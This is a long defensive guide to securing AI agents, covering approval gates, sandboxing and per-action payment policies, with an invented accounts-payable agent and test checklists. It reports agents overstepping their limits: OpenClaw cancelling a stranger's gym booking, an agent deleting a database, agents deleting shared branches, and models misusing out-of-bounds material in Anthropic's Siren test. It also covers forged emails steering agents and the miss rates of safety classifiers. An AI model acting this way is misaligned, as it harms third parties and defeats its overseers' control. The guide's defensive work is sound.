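The invented company already requires a clerk to approve payments above €2,000. Suppose it adds the account number to the clerk's screen. On Monday a forged email leads the agent to replace the account number in a supplier's record with a thief's. On Wednesday a genuine €10,000 invoice from that supplier reaches the clerk, who compares the account number on the screen with the one in the record. They match because both are the thief's. The clerk has done the check properly, but approves a payment to the thief.

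Smaller invoices would never reach a clerk. If the same supplier sends 20 invoices a month for €1,500 each, whoever controls its record can collect €30,000 a month without anyone approving a payment.

Requiring human approval for changes to bank details deals with both problems. Before a new account number takes effect, an employee calls the supplier on a phone number already on file and asks whether it has changed banks. Changes to the phone number need the same protection, because this agent can edit supplier records. Otherwise an attacker could send a new phone number first and a new account number later, and the employee would call the attacker to confirm the change.

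This gate also takes little time, because suppliers rarely change banks. If three change banks each day and each call takes ten minutes, the calls take half an hour a day. The payment gate is still worth having for other errors, such as an inflated invoice, but it can't make up for a supplier record that is already wrong.

### The gym booking, August 2026

On 10 August, Australia's ABC News reported on a man, identified as Andrew, who had let OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, book his gym classes. The agent first reserved places months further ahead than the gym's rules allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether he could move up. The agent tried to cancel the reservation of the person at the top of the list, and succeeded.

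Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* quotes the agent's message telling Andrew he had moved "from #4 to #3 already". (IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* says he took first place, which doesn't match that message.) When Andrew asked the agent to put the other person back, it could not. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its objective through a shortcut that conflicts with the user's intent.

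Andrew's side had no approval step, so after he asked a question, the agent went ahead with a cancellation that affected somebody else. Anthropic's classifier has a rule for this situation, which treats "can we fix this?" as a question and not as authorisation to make a fix.

According to IBTimes UK, the gym's website limited bookings, but the system underneath it did not enforce those limits, and nothing checked that a cancellation came from the person who had made the booking. PocketOS lost its database through a similar gap, since Railway delayed deletions made on its dashboard but not those sent through its API.

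Asking Andrew first would probably have prevented the cancellation, but it would have been the wrong protection for the stranger, because Andrew had no authority to give away someone else's place. The gym's system should have refused the request even if he had approved it. His approval would have mattered in another way, though. The three Australian computer offences that IBTimes UK considers all require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised. Without a prompt, Andrew could say that he did not know. (IBTimes UK found no reports of charges.)

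The agent ended by apologising and promising not to touch anyone else's spot. The booking system would still have accepted another cancellation, because the promise, like an approval requirement that exists only in the prompt, was not enforced.

### Blanket consent and split actions

Many users give blanket approval at the start and are never asked again. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Only 5% allowed every command, but another 43% allowed any command that starts a general-purpose interpreter such as Python. This is nearly as permissive in practice, because a Python program can delete files or send data just as a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

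Even without such a rule, an agent can go beyond what the user agreed to. An employee who tells an agent to "clean up old branches" in a code repository may mean only the copies on their own machine, but in one case in Anthropic's log, the agent set about deleting the shared ones. Anthropic's classifier makes the same kind of mistake. In tests on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the classifier let through 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but treated an earlier approval or a vague request as permission for the action.

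OpenAI recommends time-limited permissions over standing ones, and reassessing the task after each approved step that goes beyond its original scope. For the accounts-payable agent, a clerk might approve "pay this supplier's three overdue invoices today, to this account, up to €6,400 in total". This saves the clerk two prompts and lets the agent do little else.

Splitting a payment also gets around a threshold, by keeping each part too small to trigger it. A limit on the total per supplier stops the agent from paying €10,000 to one supplier in five parts, but an attacker who can create supplier records could divide the money among several suppliers with the same bank account. The payment system should therefore add up payments by destination account over a month or so. A supplier that charges €1,500 a week would then pass €2,000 in its second week and need the clerk's approval for every payment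 from then on, so the company might set a higher total for accounts that it has paid without trouble for a year.

### The case against relying on reviewers

All of this assumes that the person at the gate is paying attention, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

One consideration is the volume of work. If the agent's 400 daily invoices arrive evenly over an eight-hour day and each review takes a minute, reviewing 120 of them takes two hours. Reviewing all 400 takes six hours and 40 minutes, which leaves a single clerk little slack. If the clerk goes to lunch for an hour, 50 invoices pile up. The clerk can then review 60 an hour while 50 new ones arrive, so clearing the backlog takes five hours. With 120 reviews a day, the same lunch leaves 15 invoices waiting, and the clerk catches up in 20 minutes.

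A clerk who is five hours behind can catch up by rushing the reviews. At ten seconds each, 400 reviews take 67 minutes. The company's records will list 400 approvals whether or not the clerk rushed, so the company can't tell the difference from them unless they also include the time spent on each review.

Habit makes human approval less reliable. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to an earlier Anthropic post, and 97% by August 2026. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they can object when they have something substantial to read and are interrupted less often.

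Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so accepting the prompt did not run the dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), and the testers caught only six that it missed. The testers' attention also faded during a session, with refusals falling from about 17% of the dangerous commands early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

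Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the prompts with its classifier, and the testers had nothing at stake because they were working in a test environment. Clerks who know their suppliers and are responsible for the money would probably do better. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were just as low at the start. It could still partly be a selection effect, if the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones clicking fastest.

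Reviewers may also not understand what they are approving. Steve Tidwell, a director of threat management in the aerospace and defence industry, argues in Security Management's *The Authority Gap* that a person who reviews work done at machine speed is only a rubber stamp. Tidwell blames automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over their own judgement, and gives the example of expecting someone to spot a 0.05 mm deviation in a 10,000-line log. He proposes that people audit the rules that constrain an agent instead of its individual transactions.

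Tidwell gives no measurements, although Anthropic's measurements point the same way. The argument is convincing when an agent takes thousands of small technical steps, but much less so when it makes three phone calls a day to suppliers. Tidwell's scheme still includes individual approvals. A new agent needs explicit approval for every recommendation, and an established one needs a supervisor's approval when it attempts something unusual. Organizations therefore still have to choose which few decisions to send to people.

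### Using reviewers less often and better

A company can start by sorting actions according to how easily it could reverse them.

| Who can reverse the action | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The company, at any time | Drafting a payment; correcting a postal address | No approval, but a record |
| The company, for a limited time | Scheduling a payment for tomorrow | A delay, with a notice to someone who can cancel |
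| Somebody outside the company | Paying a genuine supplier twice | A spending cap, with approval above it |
| Nobody | Sending money to a thief; disclosing confidential prices | Approval beforehand, by two people if the stakes are high |

Changing a supplier's bank details belongs in the bottom row because of the payments that follow, even though anybody can type the old number back in. An assessor should ask what an action makes possible before deciding that it is reversible.

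Anthropic's auto mode sorts actions in a similar way. Claude Code can edit files inside the project folder without a check, because developers can review the edits and restore earlier versions. Commands that could affect anything else go to the classifier. File reads also skip the check because they change nothing, but this is reasonable only if the agent cannot send out what it has read.

**Delays.** A delay lets people object without requiring anyone to approve. New bank details could take effect after three working days, with a text message to the supplier's existing phone number. The supplier can then object, and only the supplier knows for certain whether it has changed banks. Invoices that fall due in the meantime should wait, because the old account may be closed. A short delay on cancellations, with a message to the person who had booked, would have given the stranger at the gym a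 chance to object. Delays work badly when the action is urgent, and they achieve nothing if the notice goes to a mailbox that nobody reads or that the attacker controls.

A spending cap limits losses even when reviewers miss a fraudulent request. For example, a limit of €5,000 a day on payments to recently changed accounts holds no matter how many forged requests clerks accept. But clerks must not be able to lift the cap with the same click that approves a payment.

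**Two-person approval.** The benefit of a second approver depends on how careful the two people are. If each catches 90% of forged requests and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 99%. If each catches only 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment, together they catch about 25%. In practice their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because each may assume the other has checked, and both may see the same altered record. It is better to give them different jobs, with one reading the request and the other phoning the supplier.

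The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest requiring several agents to agree on moderately risky actions, and a person to also approve the riskiest. Agents built on the same model may all be deceived by the same forged email, so their agreement is probably weaker evidence than it looks.

**A classifier as reviewer.** In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier's performance didn't change with session length. In August Anthropic made it the default reviewer for most of Claude Code's individual and team customers. This is very likely an improvement for routine commands that people were accepting 97% of the time. But a classifier that blocks 89% of dangerous commands still lets through about one in nine, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. OpenAI similarly advises against relying on a review model alone where an effect must never happen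 automatically. For the accounts-payable agent, a classifier could reasonably screen small payments for oddities, but it shouldn't replace the phone call.

### When the system only produces text

A chatbot makes no tool call that an approval gate could hold, so any check has to come between its text and the people who act on it. The CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, September 2026) describes what can happen without such a check. According to the article, an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

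The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* relays more of CNN's findings. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence and public information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report, then sent it out. Troops were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered the mistake.

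CNN's account relies on four unnamed people, and neither the Pentagon nor the command's Pacific branch responded to CNN's questions. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* reports that CNN also could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

People made every decision after the chatbot's error. The analyst circulated the report and commanders decided to act on it, but apparently nobody checked the underlying evidence until very late. They were in much the same position as the clerk who compares an account number with a record the agent has already changed. The final check worked, but the coverage doesn't make clear whether it was required or happened by luck.

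A gate would hold the report until a second analyst had opened the manifest and found the entry that supported the claim. The report would also mark which statements came from a model. Both measures take time, and some intelligence officials told CNN that the spread of AI was putting analysts under pressure to produce reports faster. An organisation that wants the second analyst's check has to allow time for it in its deadlines. The officials also described a patchwork of rules rather than a single set of guidelines for using AI tools.

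### Checklist for approval gates

An assessor should run these tests in a copy of the system that cannot reach the bank or any real supplier.

| Gap | Sign of it | Test | Evidence that closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | Completed actions have no approver's name | Have the agent change a supplier's bank details, and leave the request unanswered | The database's record shows that the request waited and then lapsed |
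| Gate only in the prompt | Only the model's instructions mention approval | Submit the tool call directly, without the model | The harness or the database refuses the call |
| Gate on one interface | The website asks for confirmation and the API does not | Try the action by every route, including file uploads | A refusal on each route |
| Gate on the payment but not on the bank details | The agent can save a new account number | Change the number, then submit a genuine invoice | The old number stays in place until someone confirms the change by phone |
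| Blanket consent | "Don't ask again" settings, or rules that allow a whole interpreter | List the standing permissions and try a harmful action under each | Narrow permissions with expiry dates, and a refusal of each harmful action |
| Approval survives a change | The system stores a "yes" against an invoice number and nothing else | Approve a payment, then alter one digit of the account; use an approval twice; use one after it expires | A refusal each time |
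| Screen omits what matters | Approvers cannot tell where the money will go | Ask clerks to describe the effect of a request from the screen alone | Correct answers, and a copy of the screen |
| Splitting | Many payments just below the limit | Send five payments of €2,000 to one account | The system holds the second payment |
| Approval by habit | Decisions within seconds and almost no refusals | Plant forged requests late in a busy day, with execution switched off | The share that clerks catch meets a target set beforehand |
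| Text that people act on unchecked | Reports without references to their evidence | Plant a false claim in a draft | The reviewer rejects it and identifies the source that contradicts it |

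## Isolation of the agent and the code it runs

A clerk who has answered 50 approval prompts may accept the next one without reading it. Isolation limits what an agent can reach even when no one is paying attention, so a harmful command that gets approved may still fail.

Suppose the accounts-payable agent writes short programs to extract figures from the spreadsheets suppliers send. A malicious spreadsheet might lead the agent to write a program that searches the machine for passwords. The program only needs to read one spreadsheet and return a few numbers, so it can run in a sandbox that contains nothing else and has no network connection. About the worst it can do there is return the wrong numbers. Isolation can't stop the agent from then paying the wrong amount, because the agent needs access to the payment system to do its job, so preventing that takes approval and policy controls.

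### Why a harness provides no isolation by itself

The harness carries out the model's tool calls but does not necessarily confine them. OpenAI's security guide warns that isolation depends on the environment where the agent runs and the controls around it. The simplest harness starts each command as an ordinary child process, with the same rights as whoever started the harness. If a developer started it, the command can read the developer's private files and keys.

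A company can run the whole agent inside a sandbox, or keep the agent outside and run only its commands inside. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes three prototypes that keep the agent outside. This design prevents the agent from modifying itself or its immediate surroundings, and makes the boundary easier to audit.

With this arrangement, some tools may run outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines shell commands, but not the user's hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) or MCP servers (separate programs that give an agent extra tools). Running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine confines these too, but may put any credentials the harness needs where the model's commands can reach them.

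The accounts-payable agent probably needs both arrangements. Its spreadsheet programs can run in a sealed sandbox, while the harness runs in a looser one that can reach only the model, the mailbox, the supplier database and the payment system.

### Comparing processes, containers, WebAssembly and virtual machines

Programs open files, start other programs and connect to networks by making system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system. An ordinary child process has the same permissions as its user. Some open-source coding agents run commands as ordinary child processes, according to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026). Operating systems also have features that restrict what a process can do, and Claude Code's built-in sandbox uses them on macOS and Linux.

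A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network, but it shares the host's kernel, so one kernel flaw can be enough to break the separation. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) therefore recommends stronger isolation for agents that run generated code. A virtual machine has its own kernel rather than sharing the host's.

WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs. A WebAssembly program can use only its own block of memory and the functions and folders the host gives it. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) calls this isolation "bulletproof", which is too strong, because the software that runs the program can have flaws and a misconfigured host can give the program too much access.

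| Technology | What separates the code from the machine | What can still go wrong | Inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary child process | The user's own permissions | The code can do anything the user can | None |
| Restricted process | Operating-system rules on files and network | Kernel flaws; rules that are too loose | Low, since the user's existing tools still work |
| Container | Its own view of files, processes and network | Kernel flaws; shared folders and keys | Somebody has to build and maintain an image with the right tools |
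| WebAssembly | Separate memory, and no access the host has not given | Flaws in the software that runs it; generous access | Many programs need recompiling or an emulator |
| Virtual machine | Its own kernel | Flaws in the virtualisation software; shared folders and keys | The most setup |

Slow startup is a much weaker objection to virtual machines than it used to be. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hosted service, E2B, whose small virtual machines start in under 200 milliseconds. If the accounts-payable agent used a new one for each of its 400 daily invoices, startup would add less than 80 seconds a day in total.

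### Why "it runs in a container" does not settle the question

Isolation depends on both the technology, which affects how hard the boundary is to break, and the configuration, which determines what is already inside it. A virtual machine that contains the production database's password and has an open internet connection may be more dangerous than an ordinary process running under an account with almost no rights.

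In a 2025 penetration test, IBM's security researchers found that an agent's container had open outbound access and held leftover secrets and data from other sessions (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*). An assessor who is told only that an agent runs in a container therefore can't conclude that it is well isolated.

An assessor who gets this answer should ask which parts of the agent run there, which folders it shares with the host machine, which network hosts it can contact, what credentials it holds, and when somebody last emptied it.

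### Files

File limits set which folders a program can read and which it can change. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes the defaults for Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex's commands can write only within the project but can read almost any file the user can, because compilers and other tools depend on files all over the machine. OpenAI acknowledges that files containing keys may remain readable. With these defaults, PocketOS's agent could probably still have found the Railway token, but it could not have used the token from a sandboxed command, because Codex also turns off network access by default.

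OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, part of the open-source agent's documentation, recommends making keys read-only if a user must share them with the sandbox. Read-only access prevents an agent from changing a file but not from copying it, so it is better to leave keys out of the sandbox altogether.

Write access can also cause harm after the session ends, because a file the agent changed may later run outside the sandbox. Codex keeps its own settings read-only for this reason, and Anthropic recommends reviewing writable folders after Claude Code has run unattended.

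To test the file limits, the tester can put a marker file containing a random phrase in a forbidden folder and try to read it with every tool the agent has. Calling the tools directly is more reliable than asking the model, which may refuse a request that the sandbox would have allowed. The tester should also put a marker file in a permitted folder, because if that one is unreadable too, the test may be broken. Trying to create an empty file in each folder tests write access.

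### Processes and system calls

Process limits prevent a program in the sandbox from inspecting or stopping programs outside it, and system-call filters block kernel features the program doesn't need. Limits on memory and the number of processes prevent a runaway program from making the machine unusable. A sample in OpenClaw's *Configuration* allows a container one gigabyte of memory and 256 processes.

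The limits also have to apply to any programs that a command starts. Otherwise, a command could accidentally escape its limits by calling an ordinary build tool. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that every descendant of a command in Codex stays inside the same boundary.

A tester can start a harmless program with an unusual name outside the sandbox, then list the running processes from inside. The name should not appear. The tester can also repeat the marker-file test from a program started by another program inside the sandbox, to see whether the same limits apply. To check for administrator rights, the tester can try to set a test machine's clock to its current time. The attempt should fail.

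None of these checks can show that the kernel has no flaws. The best available evidence is its version number and the date of its last security update. A company that needs more assurance should use a virtual machine.

### Outbound network

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that limits on file and network access are each ineffective without the other. An agent with open network access can send out any file it can read, and one with open file access could tamper with the sandbox to get network access.

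Egress control commonly uses a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that all the sandbox's traffic has to pass through. The proxy compares each requested host with a list, then forwards the request, refuses it or asks a person. When its own employees use Codex, OpenAI (2026) allows expected destinations, blocks a text-sharing site and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

The list of hosts an agent may reach can be very short. Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026) reports Anthropic's suggestion that an agent repairing broken software builds might need only two hosts, one for the code and one for the packages it uses. Customers who host the sandbox themselves have to enforce the list in their own firewall, so an assessor should test that firewall even if Anthropic's service runs the rest of the agent.

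Network limits can appear to work when they are only advisory. OpenAI's first Windows prototype used settings that directed common tools to a dead address. Git and package installers would fail as intended, so a tester who tried only Git would have passed the prototype. But Wiesen explains that a program could ignore the settings, and that some well-behaved programs would do so because of how they were written. OpenAI replaced these settings with a separate Windows user account for the agent's commands and a firewall rule that blocks that account's outbound traffic.

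Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) points out that permission to connect to a host doesn't limit the agent to a particular operation there. An agent that can reach a code-hosting site to fetch the company's code may also be able to upload that code to someone else's project. Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code reduces this risk with a proxy that checks, among other things, that the agent is uploading only to the configured branch. Everything the model reads also goes to the model's provider, with or without a sandbox.

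For a harmless test, the tester sets up a web server, leaves it off the list, and tries to send it a random phrase from inside the sandbox. The server's log shows whether the phrase arrived. The tester then adds the server to the list and confirms that the phrase gets through.

Each tool that can reach the network needs its own test. In OpenClaw, for example, sandboxed commands have no network access by default, but the optional sandboxed browser runs in a separate container with its own network. Testing only the commands would not show what the browser can reach.

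### Credentials in the environment

An agent's environment often contains credentials that nobody meant to give it, in settings files, environment variables (values the system passes to each program) or other tools' saved logins. OpenClaw's sandboxed commands do not inherit the host's environment variables. But if a user adds a key to the container's own variables, anyone who can administer the container software can read it.

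A better arrangement keeps the key outside the sandbox. The program sends its request without a key, and the proxy checks the destination, adds the key and forwards the request. Claude Managed Agents and Willison's prototypes both work this way. Because the program never has the key, it can't copy the key into a message or save it for later.

But the program can still use the key through the proxy for anything the key permits. If PocketOS had put its Railway token behind a proxy that forwarded every request to Railway, the agent could still have deleted the database. Credentials therefore need narrow permissions even when the agent can't see them. The protection may also not cover every service. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic limits it to MCP tools and "supported API calls", and recommends checking any other service before the agent goes live.

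The tester can give the proxy a dummy key for the test server and have the agent make a request. The key should appear in the server's log but not in a search of the sandbox's files and environment variables. An ordinary scan for secrets is also worth running, because it may find real keys that nobody listed.

### Data left between sessions or customers

If the accounts-payable agent reuses one sandbox all day, a program manipulated by one supplier's spreadsheet might read the prices in another's. It might also leave behind a file that misleads the agent when it processes the next invoice. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends using a new sandbox for every session and keeping some ready so that users don't have to wait.

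OpenClaw offers a container for each session, one for each agent, or a single shared container. The default is one for each agent, so two people who talk to the same agent in different chats may share a container.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026) describes a feature that saves an agent's state and restores it in a new container if the old one is lost. This helps with tasks that take hours, but it can also carry harmful files into the new container along with the useful ones. The company deploying the agent has to decide how long to keep the saved state and make sure it never passes from one customer to another.

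To check whether sessions are isolated from each other, the tester leaves a marker file in one session, ends it, and looks for the file from another session under a different customer's account. The search should include caches, temporary folders and any memory the agent keeps between conversations. The tester should repeat it some hours later, since a service may reuse old containers only when it is busy.

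### Staging, production and backups

At PocketOS, one token could delete either staging or production. To separate the two properly, a company needs different credentials for each and a network rule that stops staging from connecting to production. It should also avoid copying real data into staging, because a leak of suppliers' bank details from staging does the same harm as a leak from production.

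The tester can create a dummy supplier with the same name in both environments, have the staging agent change the supplier's postal address, and confirm that the production record hasn't changed. The tester should then try to read the production record with staging's credentials, and the attempt should fail.

The agent must not be able to delete backups. Backups must also survive deletion of the original data, unlike Railway's standard backups. Keeping them under a separate account whose credentials are never on the agent's machine meets both requirements. To check this, the tester backs up a test database and tries to delete the backup with each of the agent's credentials. The tester then deletes the database and restores it from the backup, recording how long this takes and how much data is missing.

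Restoring a backup can also cause errors. Suppose the company backs up its list of paid invoices every night and loses it just before the next backup. The restored list omits that day's 400 payments, so the agent may pay those invoices again. With an average invoice of €1,500, the company would be short €600,000 until the suppliers returned the money. The recovery plan should keep the agent switched off until someone has compared the restored list with the bank's records.

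### OpenClaw's defences and defaults

OpenClaw, the agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking, has many isolation features, but a default installation does not run the agent's commands in a sandbox. Eykholt and colleagues reviewed its code as of February 2026 and found that owners had to approve the people and devices that could connect, tools could run in containers, and a rule-based audit checked the settings. The project had also reported formal verification, which means mathematical proof that a design has certain properties. The supporting material was no longer public, so the reviewers could not determine the details.

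The agent's main session ran outside the sandbox by default, typically with all the rights of the person who had installed it. That session also read web pages and files written by strangers, so leaving it outside the sandbox was risky even if everyone who talked to the agent was trusted. The reviewers warned that an injected instruction could in theory lead the agent to change its own settings and turn off its protections.

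OpenClaw's permission rules could apply to the whole installation, an agent, a session or a tool, and it was complicated to work out which rule took priority. The IBM team expected users to make mistakes that an audit might miss, because each setting could be valid and still not do what the user wanted. The criticism is plausible, but the team reviewed the design and did not measure how often users make these mistakes.

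InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reported in September that a major update had changed the installation process and security features, among other things. The default sandbox setting does not seem to have improved. OpenClaw's documentation that month still gave it as "off", which leaves every session outside the sandbox. The "non-main" setting sandboxes every session except the main one, and "all" sandboxes the main session too.

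Once a user turns the sandbox on, it blocks network access for commands and access to the user's own workspace by default, and makes the system folder read-only. OpenClaw's `openclaw sandbox explain` command shows which settings are in effect, which partly answers the criticism about layered rules, provided that users run it. Owners can still exempt tools from the sandbox, and the documentation describes the sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary". OpenAI, which runs similar agents internally, combines sandboxing with monitoring, automatic review and separate identities for agents.

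### Convenience

Developers have good reasons to dislike sandboxes, and they will turn one off if it interrupts their work too often. With the network off, an agent can't download the packages it needs. Reproducing the setup of a developer's laptop in a container takes work, and some tools run only on the original machine. OpenAI rejected Windows' own disposable virtual machine for Codex because the agent needed the user's actual files and tools, and because the home edition of Windows doesn't include it.

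But working without a sandbox is also inconvenient. According to Wiesen, before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, users had to either approve nearly every command or let the agent run without restrictions. A sandbox lets the agent work freely inside a boundary and ask for approval only when it needs to cross it, so users see fewer prompts, and the ones they see are more likely to matter.

The best measurement of this effect comes from Anthropic, which reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Anthropic did not publish how it measured this, and its engineers may not be typical users. The figure also counts interruptions, not accidents, so it is better evidence that sandboxing is convenient than that it improves safety. Still, people who see fewer prompts may well read them more carefully.

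Better models reduce the need for a sandbox but don't remove it. In November 2026 Anthropic published a test called Siren, which uses a deliberately weakened sandbox and places material that would help with the task outside the permitted area. Exame reports that Claude Mythos 5 misused this material in 25.8% of scenarios, and the newest models did so in between 0.6% and 1.6%. These rates don't predict behaviour in ordinary use, because Anthropic designed the scenarios as temptations and ran the models without their usual safeguards. Willison adds that people who switch to cheaper or smaller models need a sandbox even more, because those models make more mistakes and are easier to manipulate.

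A company that has chosen a sandbox also has to make sure employees use it. Administrators can require Claude Code's built-in sandbox through central settings, but Anthropic describes a container that a team shares as only "a convention", since Claude Code will also run outside it. A sandbox that starts successfully may still lack the company's settings. If the settings file for Anthropic's separate sandbox program is missing, the program starts with defaults that block the network and most writing, but a rule the company added against reading a certain folder would presumably not be in effect.

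### Checklist for isolation

An assessor should run these tests with dummy data, on systems the organisation owns or has permission to test.

| Gap | Sign of it | Test | Evidence that closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | The harness starts commands under an employee's account | Read a marker file in that employee's home folder | The read fails, and a permitted marker is readable |
| Some tools run outside | The sandbox settings mention only shell commands | Repeat the marker test with file tools, MCP servers and hooks | A refusal from each |
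| Sandbox settings not in effect | Nobody has checked the settings since installation | Print the active settings and try one forbidden action | The printout matches the policy, and the action fails |
| Weak process limits | Commands run with administrator rights | List processes from inside; set a test machine's clock to its current time | Outside programs are invisible, the clock command fails, and the kernel is up to date |
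| Advisory network limits | Only proxy settings block traffic, with no firewall rule | Contact the tester's own server with several kinds of program | The server's log shows no contact until the tester adds it to the list |
| Allowlist too broad | Whole domains, or hosts nobody can explain | Upload a dummy file to a test account on an allowed host | The upload fails, or the owner has accepted the risk in writing |
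| Credentials inside | Keys in files or environment variables | Search the sandbox for a dummy key held by the proxy, and scan for real ones | The scan finds neither |
| Leftover data | One container serves several sessions | Leave a marker, then look for it as another customer, at once and hours later | The marker is gone both times |
| Staging can reach production | The same token works in both | Read a dummy production record with staging's credentials | A refusal in production's log |
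| Backups within the agent's reach | The same account holds the data and the backups | Try to delete a test backup with the agent's credentials, then restore it | A refusal, and a dated record of a successful restoration |

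## Permissions and policies enforced at each action

A sandbox can keep the accounts-payable agent away from every system it doesn't need, but the agent needs the payment system. The safety of the company's money therefore depends on which requests that system accepts.

### From a sentence to a refused payment

Suppose the company's finance policy contains this passage:

> The agent may pay for goods and services already ordered. It needs a clerk's approval once payments to one account exceed €2,000 in a month, and may never pay more than €10,000 in a single payment.

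The passage has no effect on the payment system by itself, and copying it into the prompt would only make forbidden payments less likely. Somebody has to turn it into a rule that a program can apply:

```
request: pay AMOUNT to ACCOUNT for SUPPLIER under ORDER

if the supplier record or the order is missing   -> REFUSE
if ACCOUNT differs from the supplier record      -> REFUSE
if ORDER belongs to another supplier             -> REFUSE
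if AMOUNT exceeds what is still owed on ORDER    -> REFUSE
if AMOUNT exceeds €10,000                        -> REFUSE

TOTAL = AMOUNT + payments to ACCOUNT in the past 30 days
if TOTAL exceeds €2,000
   and no clerk has approved this exact request  -> HOLD

otherwise                                        -> ALLOW
```

Here are three requests and the rule's result for each:

| Request | What the rule finds | Decision |
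|---|---|---|
| €1,400 to the account on file, for an order with €1,400 still owed | Every check passes, and the month's total is €1,400 | Allow |
| €1,400 to a new account number, taken from a forged email | The account differs from the supplier record | Refuse |
| €900 to the account on file a week after the first payment, for another order | The month's total would be €2,300 | Hold for a clerk |

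When a clerk approves the €900, the payment system should run the whole rule again before sending the money, in case the supplier's record has changed since.

The program has to get the order, the account on file and the past payments from the company's own systems. If it relied on the model to confirm that an order existed, an attacker could fake one with a forged email. Account numbers also have to match exactly. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) tested a firewall that learns an agent's normal sequence of actions. Attackers who replaced words with synonyms still evaded its looser limits 18% of the time, so the final defence was a list of exact permitted values for sensitive parameters.

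Security engineers distinguish the policy decision point, which decides whether an action is allowed, from the policy enforcement point, which then allows or blocks it. Here, a separate policy service could make the decision, and the payment system would release money only when it receives "allow". The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a central decision point that checks every request. This lets a company change a rule in one place, but the company still needs to enforce the rule everywhere that money can leave.

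Credentials set limits that hold even if the rule is wrong. The agent's credential should let it submit requests to the payment system and nothing else. The payment system's credential at the bank could have a cap of €700,000 a day, slightly above the €600,000 total for 400 average invoices. The cap would keep a mistake in the rule from costing €4 million, though the loss could still be large.

### When a credential permits more than the policy

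A system can record a correct policy and then issue a credential that permits more than the policy does. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The written policy specifies both the summary and the recipient, but the system then issues a general permission to send mail. The mail service correctly finds this credential valid and would deliver any message to any recipient.

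They express the requirement as a formula:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E gives all the effects those controls allow, α translates those effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. Every effect the controls allow must be one the policy permits.

Suppose the accounts-payable agent has a token that permits "create payment" and no other component checks the account number. The agent could then pay a stranger, which the finance policy forbids, so the condition fails even if the agent has never done it. An assessor can look for such cases by listing what each credential permits and trying, in a test copy of the system, anything on the list that the policy doesn't allow. Controls that also block some payments the policy allows would still meet the condition, but the agent would get less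 useful work done.

### Roles and attributes

Role-based access assigns permissions to a job, so any clerk or agent with the role "accounts payable" can make payments. Attribute-based access depends on facts about each request. NIST's *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) lists these as attributes of the caller, the thing the caller wants to act on, and the operation, plus conditions such as the time or the threat level. In its example, nurse practitioners in a cardiology department can view heart patients' records. A new nurse practitioner gets access once the hospital records that they have joined the department, without anyone editing the rule.

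The payment rule above is attribute-based, so the same agent can get three different answers in the same role. A role alone could not distinguish the forged account from the genuine one. But attribute-based decisions are only as reliable as the data they use, and the guide acknowledges that large attribute-based systems can become complex. They are also harder to review. An assessor can list everyone a role-based rule allows to make a payment, but has to try cases with an attribute-based rule because its answer changes with the data.

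Most companies will probably want to use both roles and attributes to control an agent's permissions. A role can set the outer limit, so that no combination of attributes ever lets the agent administer the payment system. Within that limit, attributes can determine whether each payment is allowed.

### Credentials for one task

Many agents have a single token that works for months and covers everything they might need. OpenAI recommends issuing credentials for each task instead. When work begins, the company's system creates a task token that records the agent, the person or system that started the work, and what the task permits. The harness then exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that covers a particular resource and action.

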